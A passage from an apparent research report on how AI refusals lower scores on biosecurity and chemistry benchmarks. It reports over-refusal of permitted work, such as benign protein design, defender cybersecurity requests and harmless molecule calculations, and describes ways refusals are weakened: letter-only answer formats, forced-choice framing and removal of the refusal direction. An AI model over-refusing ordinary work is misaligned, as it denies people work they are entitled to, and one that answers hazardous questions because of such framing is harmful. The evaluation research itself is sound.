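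A refusal-corrected score, which counts only the tasks the model answered, would be a poor substitute here because Fable 5.1's refusals depended heavily on the subject. It almost always refused tasks about pathogens, such as how a virus escapes immunity, and refused some about how human genetic variants affect drug response. It seldom refused to write code for cleaning and adjusting data, so the corrected score would mostly reflect that work.

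### When the versions differ in more than refusals

Developers can make a helpful-only model by leaving out the safety training or by training the refusals away afterwards. Both approaches can change other things, such as answer length or how well the model follows a required format. An evaluator can check for this by giving both versions a harmless test of similar difficulty that neither refuses. If the helpful-only version scores two points lower on the harmless test, the gap between the versions on the hazardous test is probably about two points smaller than the effect of refusals.

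Both versions also have to be tested with the same set-up. SecureBio's summary gives Sol's knowledge scores without Codex, while OpenAI's card gives scores for the strongest configurations. Comparing one version with Codex to the other without it would mix the effect of the software with the effect of refusals.

If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the versions with and without refusal training will both lack that knowledge. Comparing even a well-matched pair will then correctly show that refusal training didn't lower scores on those questions.

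Few outsiders can make these comparisons. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026 and reported results only for versions that still refused. OpenAI supplied a helpful-only version for the Sol tests a few months later. Anthropic says it has outside evaluators test models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Developers choose which models and testers to include, so the published comparisons may not show how much refusals typically lower scores.

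## Multiple-choice against open-ended questions

Few outsiders can get a helpful-only model, but anyone can change the format of a question. If a model refuses to name an enzyme in an open-ended question but picks it out of a list, the multiple-choice version has revealed knowledge that the refusal hid. Many evaluators choose multiple-choice tests because they are easy to mark, and the format may already be keeping refusals from lowering their scores.

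### The same questions with and without options

The most direct evidence comes from Epifantsev and colleagues, who gave two small open-weight models each of the 3,668 WMDP questions in two forms. The models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, both with about eight billion parameters.

In the multiple-choice form, the researchers told the model to output only the letter of the correct answer. In the open-ended form, they removed the four options and told the model to answer as accurately as possible. Questions that begin "Which of the following" make no sense without options, so they reworded 830 questions. These were 13% of the cybersecurity questions, 31% of the biology questions and 43% of the chemistry questions.

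A model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time, so the researchers collected ten open-ended replies to each question from Llama and eight from Qwen. The refusal rates below are based on these replies.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended replies | 36,680 | 29,344 |
| Refusals among them | 3,713 | 375 |
| Open-ended refusal rate | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| Multiple-choice refusal rate | Almost zero | Almost zero |

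Even the questions that Llama refused in most of its open-ended replies almost always got a letter in multiple choice.

The multiple-choice refusal rate is based only on the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so it would miss less likely refusals. This probably made little difference. Llama's refusals nearly always start with "I", as in "I can't help with that". On multiple-choice questions that it usually refused in open form, the probability of a reply starting with "I" was below 1%, so sampling ten replies would have produced very few refusals.

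The open-ended rates may be too low, because phrase matching misses most soft refusals. Counting those would widen the gap between the formats.

Qwen's refusals were concentrated in a few questions. Epifantsev and colleagues worked with 67 questions that Qwen refused at least once. If those were all the questions it refused, it refused each one an average of 5.6 times in eight replies. Random refusals at the same overall rate would have affected about 360 questions. Asking Qwen again would therefore often have produced another refusal, but giving it four options nearly always produced an answer.

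### Whether the refused questions were harder

Epifantsev and colleagues grouped the questions by how often Llama refused them in open-ended form: never, one to five times out of ten, or six to ten times. Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was about the same in all three groups. In several subject areas, it scored at least as high on the questions it refused six or more times as on those it never refused. The researchers found no statistically significant correlation between how many times Llama refused a question and whether it answered the multiple-choice version correctly.

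This is relevant to *b* in the deflation formula, the accuracy that a model would have had on the questions it refused. The usual assumption is that *b* equals *a*, the accuracy on the questions it answered, and this looks like a good assumption for Llama on WMDP.

Refusals lowered Llama's open-ended score by at most 10.1 points and Qwen's by at most 1.3. If each model would have correctly answered half of the questions it refused, Llama lost about 5 points and Qwen about 0.6.

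The correlation could be real even though it isn't significant, but it would have to be fairly small. In a later test, Epifantsev and colleagues used 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open form and answered correctly in multiple choice. If Llama's multiple-choice accuracy on all the questions it mostly refused was about 60%, there were roughly 260 such questions, and the accuracy figure has a margin of error of about six points. Because Llama refused in only a tenth of its open-ended replies, a six-point error in *b* would change the estimated deflation by 0.6 points.

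The larger uncertainty is that the researchers did not mark the open-ended answers. They measured *b* with the options visible, but deflation on an open-ended test depends on what the model could have answered without them. Suppose Llama can pick the right letter for 60% of the questions in both groups, but the refused questions ask about procedures and the others ask for names. Recalling a procedure is harder than recognising one, so *b* could be well below *a* on the open-ended test even though the multiple-choice scores match.

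### What happens inside the models

Epifantsev and colleagues also looked inside the two models for the cause of the difference. A language model processes a prompt in layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 and Qwen3-8B has 36. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in the prompt. The last layer's activation determines the probability of each possible next token.

They first used a tuned lens, which trains a small conversion for each layer to predict the model's final next-token probabilities from that layer's activations. This shows roughly where in the model an answer forms. In multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The jump looked the same whether or not the model refused the open-ended version of the question, and the probability of starting a refusal stayed near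 zero throughout.

In the open-ended form, the probability of a refusal opening climbed gradually rather than jumping, from layer 11 to layer 25 in Llama and from layer 16 to layer 35 in Qwen. It rose further on questions that the model refused more often.

These curves track only the first token of a refusal, which identifies refusals more reliably for Llama than for Qwen. Llama began 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other replies with "I". Other replies were far more common, so about 87% of the replies beginning with "I" were refusals. For Qwen, the markers were "I" and "As" (from "As a language model"), and only about 60% of replies beginning with either were refusals.

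The second tool was the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. To find this direction, Epifantsev and colleagues used a separate collection of prompts called BeaverTails. They averaged the activations for prompts that the model refused and subtracted the average for those it didn't. They then used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely the activation for each WMDP question matched the refusal direction.

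| Prompts given to Llama (layer 11) | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | About 0.03 |
| Mostly refused WMDP questions, in multiple-choice form | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions, in open-ended form | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful prompts | About 0.34 |

These questions lay about a quarter of the way from the harmless prompts to the harmful ones when they were open-ended, but were almost indistinguishable from harmless prompts when they were multiple-choice. Removing the refusal direction from the activations made the model less likely to refuse the open-ended questions but hardly changed which letter it chose on the multiple-choice ones. This suggests that the direction represents refusal rather than knowledge of the answer.

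Both of these results are correlations. To test for a cause, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads in Llama that most raised the probabilities of the letters A to D. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a prompt to another. On questions that Llama mostly refused in open form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64–0.65, and the probability of a refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off randomly chosen heads from the same layers changed almost nothing.

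About a third of the probability that the correct letter lost went to the refusal opening, which is one of about 128,000 possible tokens. Some rise was inevitable, because lowering one token's probability always raises that of others, but a share this large supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing. The effect is still small, since the altered model would give the correct letter about 13 times as often as it would begin a refusal.

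Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that a fast process for picking a letter pre-empts the slower build-up to a refusal. The order of events in Llama suggests this is only part of the explanation. Multiple-choice questions already looked harmless at layer 11, but the correct letter didn't become likely until layers 15 to 18. The heads the researchers switched off are later still, in layers 24 to 31. Something in the multiple-choice prompt must therefore weaken refusal before the model settles on a letter.

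### The instruction to give only a letter

The most likely candidate is the instruction to reply with only a letter. Epifantsev and colleagues tested this on the 154 questions described above by varying the instructions while keeping the four options.

When the prompt listed the options but had no instruction to give only a letter, the probability that the response opened with a refusal was still about 0.5. Adding a sentence saying that this was a multiple-choice question with one correct option left that probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the instruction to give only a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. It made no difference whether this instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message, and three different wordings had similar effects.

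Llama had refused each of these questions in at least six of ten open-ended replies. The options may therefore have made refusals somewhat less common, but the instruction accounts for most of the drop. The researchers had selected questions that Llama got right in multiple choice, which helps explain the high probability of the correct letter. That selection doesn't explain the fall in refusals, because the same fall occurred on questions that Llama got wrong.

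The label "multiple choice" is therefore too broad to predict refusals. One evaluator might require a single letter, while another might let the model discuss each option first. Both would report a multiple-choice score, but this evidence suggests that the second evaluator should expect more refusals. Readers could tell which format was used if evaluators published their prompts.

The evidence that multiple choice reduces refusals is much stronger than the evidence for why it does. Both models refused far less in multiple choice, and the tuned lens and the instruction test gave similar results for both, but the refusal direction gave a clear result only for Llama. Qwen's similarities were all close to zero, and its sample of refused questions numbered only 67. Switching off heads in Qwen barely affected its choice of letter, and refusals did not return. Epifantsev and colleagues report that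 this test failed under the system prompt that demands a letter, so the causal evidence doesn't cover the condition that suppresses refusals most.

*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) found that forced-choice questions often weakened refusal across 14 models when every option was unsafe and none let the model decline.

### Removing the options also makes questions harder

A model may score lower on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice questions even if it refuses nothing. Multiple-choice options let it guess, rule out implausible answers and recognise an answer it couldn't have recalled.

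Guessing alone can matter more than refusals. Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random among four options for the rest. Its multiple-choice score, *s*, is then

s = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

Without the options it would score only *k*, so removing them lowers its score by (1 − s) ÷ 3. A model that scores 60% in multiple choice would lose about 13 points this way, while refusals could have lowered Llama's score by at most 10.1 points.

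Evaluators can isolate the effect of difficulty by using harmless questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the two formats on 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Five large models answered each question in both formats and in two set-ups, one with a single request and one that combined the results of several requests, giving 500 responses per format.

The models got 427 questions right in multiple choice (85.4%) and 381 right in open-ended form (76.2%), a gap of 9.2 points. All five scored 7 to 11 points higher in multiple choice. For a multiple-choice score of 85.4%, the guessing formula predicts a gap of 4.9 points, so guessing could explain about half of the observed gap.

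Some of the gap came from faulty conversion, which left three of the 50 open-ended questions referring to options that were no longer there. With single requests, where each model answered each question once, removing those three questions reduced the gap from 8.8 points (22 of 250 answers) to 6.0 points (14 of 235).

WMDP carries the same risk, since Epifantsev and colleagues had to reword more than a fifth of its questions. A model given an incomplete question may reply that it can't tell which items the user means, and phrase matching could count that reply as a refusal.

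Marking can also differ between formats. Gringras used software to read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice test and a judge model to decide whether each open-ended answer was correct. A judge that was too strict would make the open-ended questions look harder than they are, and one that was too lenient would make them look easier.

The 9.2-point gap can't serve as a standard correction for other tests. On three safety benchmarks, Gringras found gaps in the opposite direction, with open-ended scores higher by 4.8 points on a test of social bias, 5.7 on a test of common misconceptions, and 19.6 on a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear. Those benchmarks reward different behaviour, so their results are weak evidence about knowledge, but they show that the effect of format depends on what a test measures. Gringras did not test knowledge of chemical or biological weapons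 and leaves open whether format would have a similar effect there.

### OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA

OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark by the research organisation FutureHouse, into short-answer questions. ProtocolQA takes common published laboratory protocols and inserts a serious error into each. A question describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI describes the short-answer versions as harder and more realistic. A scientist troubleshooting a failed experiment doesn't have a list of four possible causes that is certain to include the right one.

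Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the open-ended test, and OpenAI set its threshold at their 80th-percentile score of 54%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5%, the highest in its family. All the models in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card also scored below the threshold.

Refusals explain little of GPT-6 Astra's shortfall. Its raw score of 41.36% and upper-bound score of 45.37% match 134 correct answers, 13 refusals and 177 wrong answers in 324 responses, or three runs of the test. Even if all 13 refusals had been correct answers, Astra would have scored almost nine points below the threshold.

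Astra did worse on open-ended ProtocolQA than on a multiple-choice biology test, but refusals from its safety training can account for at most four points of the difference. The lack of answer options, the difficulty of the questions and strict marking are better explanations for the rest. Separating their effects would require Astra's score on the original multiple-choice versions of the same 108 questions.

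### What a clean estimate needs

A comparison of raw scores in two formats combines the effect of refusals with the effect of difficulty. A helpful-only version of the model can separate them, because it faces the same change in difficulty but doesn't refuse. The calculation takes the launch version's gap between formats and subtracts the helpful-only version's gap:

extra deflation in open-ended form = (launch multiple-choice score − launch open-ended score) − (helpful-only multiple-choice score − helpful-only open-ended score)

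Suppose the launch version scores 70% in multiple choice and 48% in open-ended form, while the helpful-only version scores 71% and 57%. The launch version loses 22 points when the answer options are removed, and the helpful-only version loses 14. Refusals therefore lower the launch version's score by eight points more in open-ended form than in multiple choice, assuming that any other differences between the two versions affect both formats equally.

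Evaluators without a helpful-only version can compare refusal-corrected scores in the two formats, but they would again have to guess *b*. They could also estimate the effect of difficulty from harmless questions of the same kind. For a laboratory test, ordinary questions about failed experiments would be better than MMLU, which is a poor choice because it asks mostly for facts, and removing the options may change the difficulty of its questions by a different amount.

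The effect of the instructions also needs to be separated from the effect of the options. A test can show options or not, and it can demand a very short reply or not, which gives four possible conditions. Epifantsev and colleagues tested three of them.

| | Model may reply freely | Model must reply very briefly |
|---|---|---|
| No options | Main open-ended test | Not tested |
| Four options | Instruction test | Main multiple-choice test |

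The missing condition is an open-ended question that allows only a short answer, such as the name of an enzyme. If refusals disappeared there too, requiring brevity would be enough to prevent them, and evaluators could keep the greater realism of open-ended questions without losing as many points. If refusals remained, answering with a letter would itself have to reduce them, perhaps because a letter contains no hazardous words.

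Everything else should stay the same in all four conditions, including the model version, the provider's filters and the amount of reasoning allowed. The same judge should classify refusals in every condition, using a definition that includes soft refusals. In Gringras's safety tests, classifying refusals by keyword instead of with a judge model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

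The test also needs plenty of questions. If a fifth of the answers switch between right and wrong when the options are removed, the gap between formats has a margin of error of about nine points with 100 questions and about 2.4 points with WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. The difference between two such gaps usually has an even larger margin of error, so an extra loss of eight points on a 100-question test could easily be due to chance.

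VCT would be a good benchmark for trying this because it already exists in multiple-response and open-ended forms. SecureBio also had access to a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with the biology filters off. The same access to a future model would provide everything needed for the calculation, though with only 322 questions in VCT, only a fairly large effect would be detectable.

### Large models that refuse multiple-choice questions

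WMDP results for some larger models fit the pattern in Llama and Qwen. Of the four models Meta tested on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, only gpt-oss-120b refused any, and it refused fewer than 2% in each subject.

On other tests, however, large models have refused many multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of HPCT and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, although both only had to pick the true statements from a list. GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of WCB, which required written answers, so unlike Llama, it refused more of the multiple-choice test than of the open-ended one.

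Format alone predicts refusals poorly, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the four tests behind OpenAI's High rating show. If refusals earned no points, the refusal rate on each test is the upper-bound score minus the raw score.

| Test | Format | Astra's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple choice, four options | 26.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple response | 7.3% |
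| TroubleshootingBench | Open-ended | 15.0% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Open-ended | 4.0% |

Astra refused most on the four-option test, the format in which Llama and Qwen almost never refused. Its refusal rate also differed nearly fourfold both between the two multiple-choice tests and between the two open-ended tests.

Hazard level is the most obvious explanation. Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting covers every stage of creating a biological threat, while ProtocolQA uses common published protocols. WMDP also has the four-option format, but its developers removed the questions they judged sensitive. In a test of whether models can underperform on purpose, OpenAI reports 84.8% accuracy for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 400 WMDP questions when they were trying normally. If that figure holds for Astra alone, Astra refused at most 15.2% of those questions, and probably far fewer, since it could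 only have refused 15.2% if it got every other question right.

The measurements inside Llama are consistent with this explanation. Even the WMDP questions that it usually refused were only about a quarter of the way from harmless to harmful prompts. Requiring a letter as the answer may be enough to suppress a mild tendency to refuse but not a strong one. Epifantsev and colleagues could have missed this limit because few WMDP questions would trigger a strong tendency to refuse.

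How hazardous a subject is only partly explains refusal rates. Opus 4 refused over half of the questions in MBCT, which covers routine methods, while gpt-oss-120b refused none in HPCT, which covers some of the most worrying pathogens. Models differ in what they treat as hazardous, and a later section compares them.

**Reasoning before answering** could also weaken the effect of the format. Epifantsev and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning and read the first token of each reply, so neither model could consider the request before answering. A reasoning model can write hundreds of words first and may conclude while doing so that it should refuse. An instruction to give only a letter doesn't restrict this reasoning, because it applies only to the final answer.

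But reasoning isn't enough to produce refusals. When SecureBio ran the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the model refused almost nothing on the three multiple-response tests. It refused 4.9% of the open-ended WCB, so this large reasoning model, like Llama and Qwen, refused more often on open-ended questions. The tests cover different material, though, and WCB may have contained more questions that GPT-5.5 would refuse in any format.

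API filters could cause refusals in any format, since an instruction to answer with only a letter may not affect a filter that checks for hazardous content. Answer options might even make a block more likely, since a multiple-response question adds four to ten statements that may contain a term that triggers the filter.

Filters can outweigh a model's own refusals, as they did in the tests of biology agents described earlier. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* also reports that the combinations of model and harness that refused more routine tasks refused more of the disguised hazards (correlation 0.91). LatchBio takes this as a sign that the wording of a request triggers both kinds of refusal.

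A filter could also explain why GPT-5.4 refused more of HPCT, which covers dangerous pathogens, than of WCB. GPT-5.5 refused more of WCB than of HPCT with filters off, but SecureBio doesn't say whether filters were on for GPT-5.4.

Filters do not explain Astra's refusals well. OpenAI identified the refusals with probes, which are usually simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and it attributes the large jumps in the adjusted scores mostly to safety training. A safety-trained model can therefore refuse more than a quarter of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test without a filter. A filter could still explain Opus 4's refusals on HPCT.

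Some of these explanations would be easy to test. Qwen3-8B has a reasoning mode and public weights, so anyone could repeat the WMDP experiment with reasoning switched on. If the model then refused multiple-choice questions, room to reason would be part of the explanation. Testing the role of hazard is harder, because the same model must answer mild and severe questions in both formats, and most of the severe questions are private. SecureBio could run this test with HPCT by removing the statements from its questions, asking for written answers and keeping the filters off.

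## How wording and subject change refusals

Two evaluators can test the same knowledge in the same format and still record different refusal rates if only one of them mentions a toxin. Several studies have kept the task fixed and changed either its wording or the subject it names, such as a protein or a chemical. Unlike rewording, changing the subject may also change the knowledge required, and a model can know more about one protein than another. Most of these studies recorded whether models refused but not whether their answers were correct, so the drop in scores has to be inferred.

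### The same task with a more dangerous target

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 triples. Each triple repeats the same task with three different target proteins. The benign target is a human protein with no biosecurity flags. The borderline target comes from a priority pathogen or an organism that needs a laboratory at the second-highest biosafety level. The dual-use target is a toxin, or comes from an organism that US rules restrict or that needs the highest biosafety level. In one triple, the task is to design a protein that binds to the target, which is a human growth-factor receptor in the benign prompt, a tuberculosis protein in the borderline prompt and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use prompt.

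The team ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models. In a neutral system prompt, they told the model to be a helpful computational biology assistant and answer as completely as possible. For 18 of the models, three judge models from unrelated companies classified each reply, and the team used the most common label.

| Target | Refusals | Refusals plus partial or evasive answers |
|---|---|---|
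| Benign | 20.0% | 38.0% |
| Borderline | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| Dual-use | 41.8% | 55.3% |

Few models matched these averages. Grok 4.20 refused 3% of benign, 54% of borderline and 82% of dual-use prompts. Kimi K2.6 refused more than 90% of each type, and several models refused almost nothing.

The prompts in a triple differ in more than the target. In the published example, the verbs and suggested software also change, and the dual-use prompt labels its target a toxin and a select agent, the US term for a restricted pathogen or toxin. A model could therefore refuse because of the label without recognising the protein.

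RefusalBench can't separate the effect of the label from that of the hazard, because both change together. The agent tasks from Wintermute and colleagues pair alarming labels with routine work and harmless-sounding labels with hidden hazards. The routine tasks mostly drew more refusals than the hazardous ones. One routine task names a snake toxin but resembles antivenom research, while a hazardous one asks in plain language for a protein whose toxicity is apparent only from the attached file.

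The type of task also changed refusals, even when the target was a harmless human protein. Weidener and colleagues give the most detail for Anthropic's four models.

| Task | Benign prompts | Refusal rate on benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a structure | 5 | 10.1% |
| Designing a protocol | 5 | 25.0% |
| Writing analysis scripts | 5 | 27.0% |
| Designing a binding protein | 9 | 33.9% |
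| Designing a new protein | 6 | 39.2% |
| Designing a sequence | 6 | 48.3% |
| Designing an enzyme | 8 | 83.6% |
| Making a protein more stable | 3 | 100% |

The same four models refused every dual-use prompt and every borderline prompt except those about scripts, of which they refused 35%.

Weidener and colleagues think refusals depend on how directly someone could use the output to cause harm. A filter that reacted only to pathogen names would not produce these differences between tasks on human proteins. But each task has its own vocabulary, and they concede they can't rule out a keyword explanation without testing paraphrases. Some of the rates also come from very few prompts.

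### The same questions under different system prompts

Weidener and colleagues then tested how much their choice of system prompt mattered by running 36 of the prompts on five models under four alternatives. These were no system prompt, a prompt giving the model the role of a senior researcher who weighs dual-use risks, a prompt stating that the user was a credentialed researcher, and a prompt with instructions to refuse when in doubt.

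| Model | Original prompt | None | Model as researcher | User vouched for | Told to refuse | Range of the four alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% | 5.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 6.7 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% | 26.7 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 35.6 points |
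| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% | 86.7 points |

Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. Most of the variation in the other models came from the instruction to refuse, which nobody measuring knowledge would give. Without that instruction, refusal rates for Mistral Large 3 and Nova Pro didn't vary, and DeepSeek R1's range shrank to 10.6 points.

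Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under every system prompt, so their refusal rates varied only on the 12 benign prompts. Those rates ranged from 83% to 100% for Opus and from 42% to 62% for Sonnet. Sonnet refused most when the system prompt vouched for the user, but with only 12 prompts, the difference could be due to chance. Most of both models' refusals were filter blocks, which may be why the system prompt made so little difference.

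The team's method of counting refusals affected the measured refusal rate more than most of the system prompts did. One judge model mislabelled many long technical answers as non-responsive. DeepSeek R1's refusal rate without a system prompt was 93.3% when the team counted that label as a refusal and 15.0% when it did not.

### The same chemistry request for different compounds

*ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with the same types of request about 100 compounds from risk lists and 200 reference compounds that had shown no activity in toxicity tests. When asked for practical help making, preparing or obtaining a compound, the models explicitly refused 22.1% of the time for the risk-list compounds and 6.1% for the reference compounds. They gave substantial help 74.8% and 90.5% of the time, respectively.

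The models refused slightly less often for reference compounds that structurally resembled dangerous ones (5.4%) than for those that didn't (6.8%). Recognition of particular compounds, rather than chemical structure, therefore seems to have triggered the refusals.

*onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) asked 11 models how to synthesise 282 compounds ranging from benign to banned. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 refused 7% of requests for benign compounds, 42% for substances banned in sport and 97% for chemical warfare agents. Claude Opus 5 refused none of the benign or sports-related requests and 66% of those for warfare agents.

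They also identified each compound in four ways, including its common name and a line of text that encodes its structure. For one class of compound, the average refusal rate differed by about 15 points between two of these notations. No notation consistently raised or lowered refusals across models and classes. The comparison leaves out replies in which the model failed to identify the compound, so a lack of recognition doesn't explain the difference.

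Wang and colleagues also provide a rare measurement of how changing the subject affects a score. Claude Fable 5 refused some of their 800 calculation questions, even though these ask for non-hazardous properties such as a molecule's weight or number of rings. Wang and colleagues scored Fable 5 once with refusals marked wrong and once with Opus 5 answering the refused questions. The refusal-corrected scores below are calculated from their results.

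| Reasoning effort | Questions refused | Raw score | Refusal-corrected score | Score with Opus 5 filling in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | 85.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Medium | 60 | 86.5% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| High | 75 | 87.5% | 96.6% | 96.4% |

At high effort, refusals lowered Fable 5's score by about nine points. Opus 5 got roughly 95% of the refused questions right, about the same as its score on the whole test, so these questions were no harder than the rest. This is why the ordinary correction works so well here. However, Opus 5's answers only approximate what Fable 5 would have written.

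Most of the refusals concerned biologics, which are drugs made of large biological molecules. On the 160 biologics questions, Fable 5 scored 60% when refusals were marked wrong and 95% when Opus 5 answered the questions it refused. These questions used the same kinds of calculations as the rest of the test, so the choice of molecule alone lowered the score by about 35 points. Fable 5's biology safeguards may have misclassified these molecules as dangerous.

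### Requests from cybersecurity defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study by the data company Scale AI, uses 2,390 legitimate requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B) refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 43.8% for requests about securing systems, 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for analysing logs.

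Prompts containing any of 11 attack-related terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. The two groups are different prompts that students wrote for different purposes, although the study describes them as equivalent in meaning. A student who mentions an exploit may well be asking for something more sensitive than one who doesn't.

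The published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained an attack term, and that these prompts account for about 37 of the 291 refusals. The other refusals, roughly seven in eight, must have had another cause. A classifier that used only the presence of an attack term or a claim of authorisation therefore predicted refusals little better than chance.

The method of detecting refusals may also exaggerate the effect of vocabulary. The researchers searched replies for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might easily contain. In a check of 200 replies, the search counted 50% as refusals and human reviewers counted 35%. It is also unclear which kinds of reply the 12.2% covers. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes it as outright refusals only, but the full study says it includes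 soft refusals and vague answers.

Students who said they were authorised, for example by mentioning their team or the competition, were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). To test whether these claims caused the difference, the researchers used versions of the refused prompts rewritten without them, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

That fall is weaker evidence than it looks. The 21.8% covers all prompts with such claims, but the researchers appear to have rewritten only those that a model had refused, so the rate could hardly have risen. About 37% of the refused prompts got an answer after rewriting. Models often refuse a prompt once and answer it on a second attempt, and the study doesn't report results for resending the refused prompts unchanged. If 37% of the unchanged prompts would also have got an answer, removing the claims made no difference.

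The study's highest refusal rate was 50%, for prompts with both an attack term and a claim of authorisation. This figure is even less certain, because the other published rates imply that it comes from only about ten prompts.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) supports the idea that claims of authority can increase refusals. The small models it tested refused far more criminal-law requests when the same requests began with a claim to be working for a lawyer or a supreme court. Rewording the lawyer claim made little difference for Llama, which refused 11 of 200 requests with one version and 12 with another, but a paraphrase raised refusals from 34 to 57 for the open model Apertus.

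Refusals can also depend on the material that accompanies a request. In *Willing but Unable* (2026), a code model with seven billion parameters received identical instructions to write a certain security flaw into two sets of programs. It refused about 73% of requests for one set, which consisted of longer web applications, and 5% for the other. A larger model refused every request in both sets.

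### Paraphrases and single words

No published test seems to compare refusal rates on original and reworded WMDP or VCT questions in the same format. Epifantsev and colleagues reworded some WMDP questions but also changed their format.

The best-controlled evidence comes from general safety prompts. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They replaced one word with a synonym in harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that they expected to be unimportant changed the rate by at most 2 points. This comparison rules out the possibility that the models would have answered more often on a second attempt anyway, which the Scale AI study could not rule out.

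In another test, adding one harm-related word that had nothing to do with the request raised refusals by 10 to 49 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations should control vocabulary. Their synonym test targeted the words most likely to affect refusals, so an ordinary paraphrase would probably have a smaller effect.

Wording can also greatly change refusal rates on everyday subjects. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) compared several ways of asking a model to recommend a local business. For doctors and nursing homes, one wording never led to a refusal, while two others did 64–84% of the time.

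*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that paraphrasing changed refusals considerably when older models judged whether a text was offensive, but hardly at all when they judged whether one sentence followed from another. Wording probably matters most for questions that a model is already close to refusing, which may be a small share of WMDP.

### From refusal rates to scores

When refusals earn nothing, score deflation is *rb*. If *b* is the same for two wordings of a benchmark, their raw scores therefore differ by

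difference in raw score = (r₂ − r₁)b

Suppose a model would get 60% of a benchmark's questions right if it answered them all. It refuses 5% of the questions when they are worded plainly and 25% when the wording is more alarming, and the refused questions are as hard as the rest.

| Score | Plain wording | Alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 57% | 45% |
| Refusal-corrected | 60% | 60% |
| Upper bound | 62% | 70% |

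The alarming wording lowers the raw score by 12 points and raises the upper bound by 8. Only the refusal-corrected score stays the same, and that depends on how hard the refused questions are. If the model would have answered 90% of the additional refused questions correctly, its raw score with the alarming wording would be 39% and its refusal-corrected score 52%.

Light rewording probably wouldn't cause a 20-point difference in refusals. The largest effect of a synonym in tests by Zhang and colleagues was 28 points, and only on prompts that the model tended to refuse. If such prompts make up a fifth of a benchmark, that effect changes the overall refusal rate by 5.6 points and, with a *b* of 60%, the raw score by 3.4 points.

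A few percentage points can still decide whether a model passes a threshold. GPT-5.5 Pro got 49 of 60 questions right (81.7%) on OpenAI's Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting test, which has an 80% threshold. If different wording had led it to refuse two of those 49, its raw score would have been 78.3%.

Changing the subject affects scores less predictably, because *a* and *b* can change along with *r*. In RefusalBench, the average refusal rate was 21.8 points higher for dual-use targets than for benign ones. If *b* were 50% for both, that difference would lower a test score by about 11 points. But models may know less about a rare toxin than about a well-studied human protein, in which case part of any drop in score would come from that gap in knowledge.

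Varying the wording of a benchmark's prompts makes its refusal rate less dependent on any one phrase. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureBio's refusal test, whose prompts differ in length, tone, framing and directness. RefusalBench's prompts follow templates, so a phrase that triggers refusals could affect many of them at once.

Giving every model the same wording doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Zhang and colleagues ranked words by how strongly each one pushed a model towards refusal. The rankings for seven of their models correlated with the eighth's at only 0.36 to 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order. A benchmark's vocabulary can therefore lower one model's score more than another's, even if both know the same amount.

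## Differences between model families and versions

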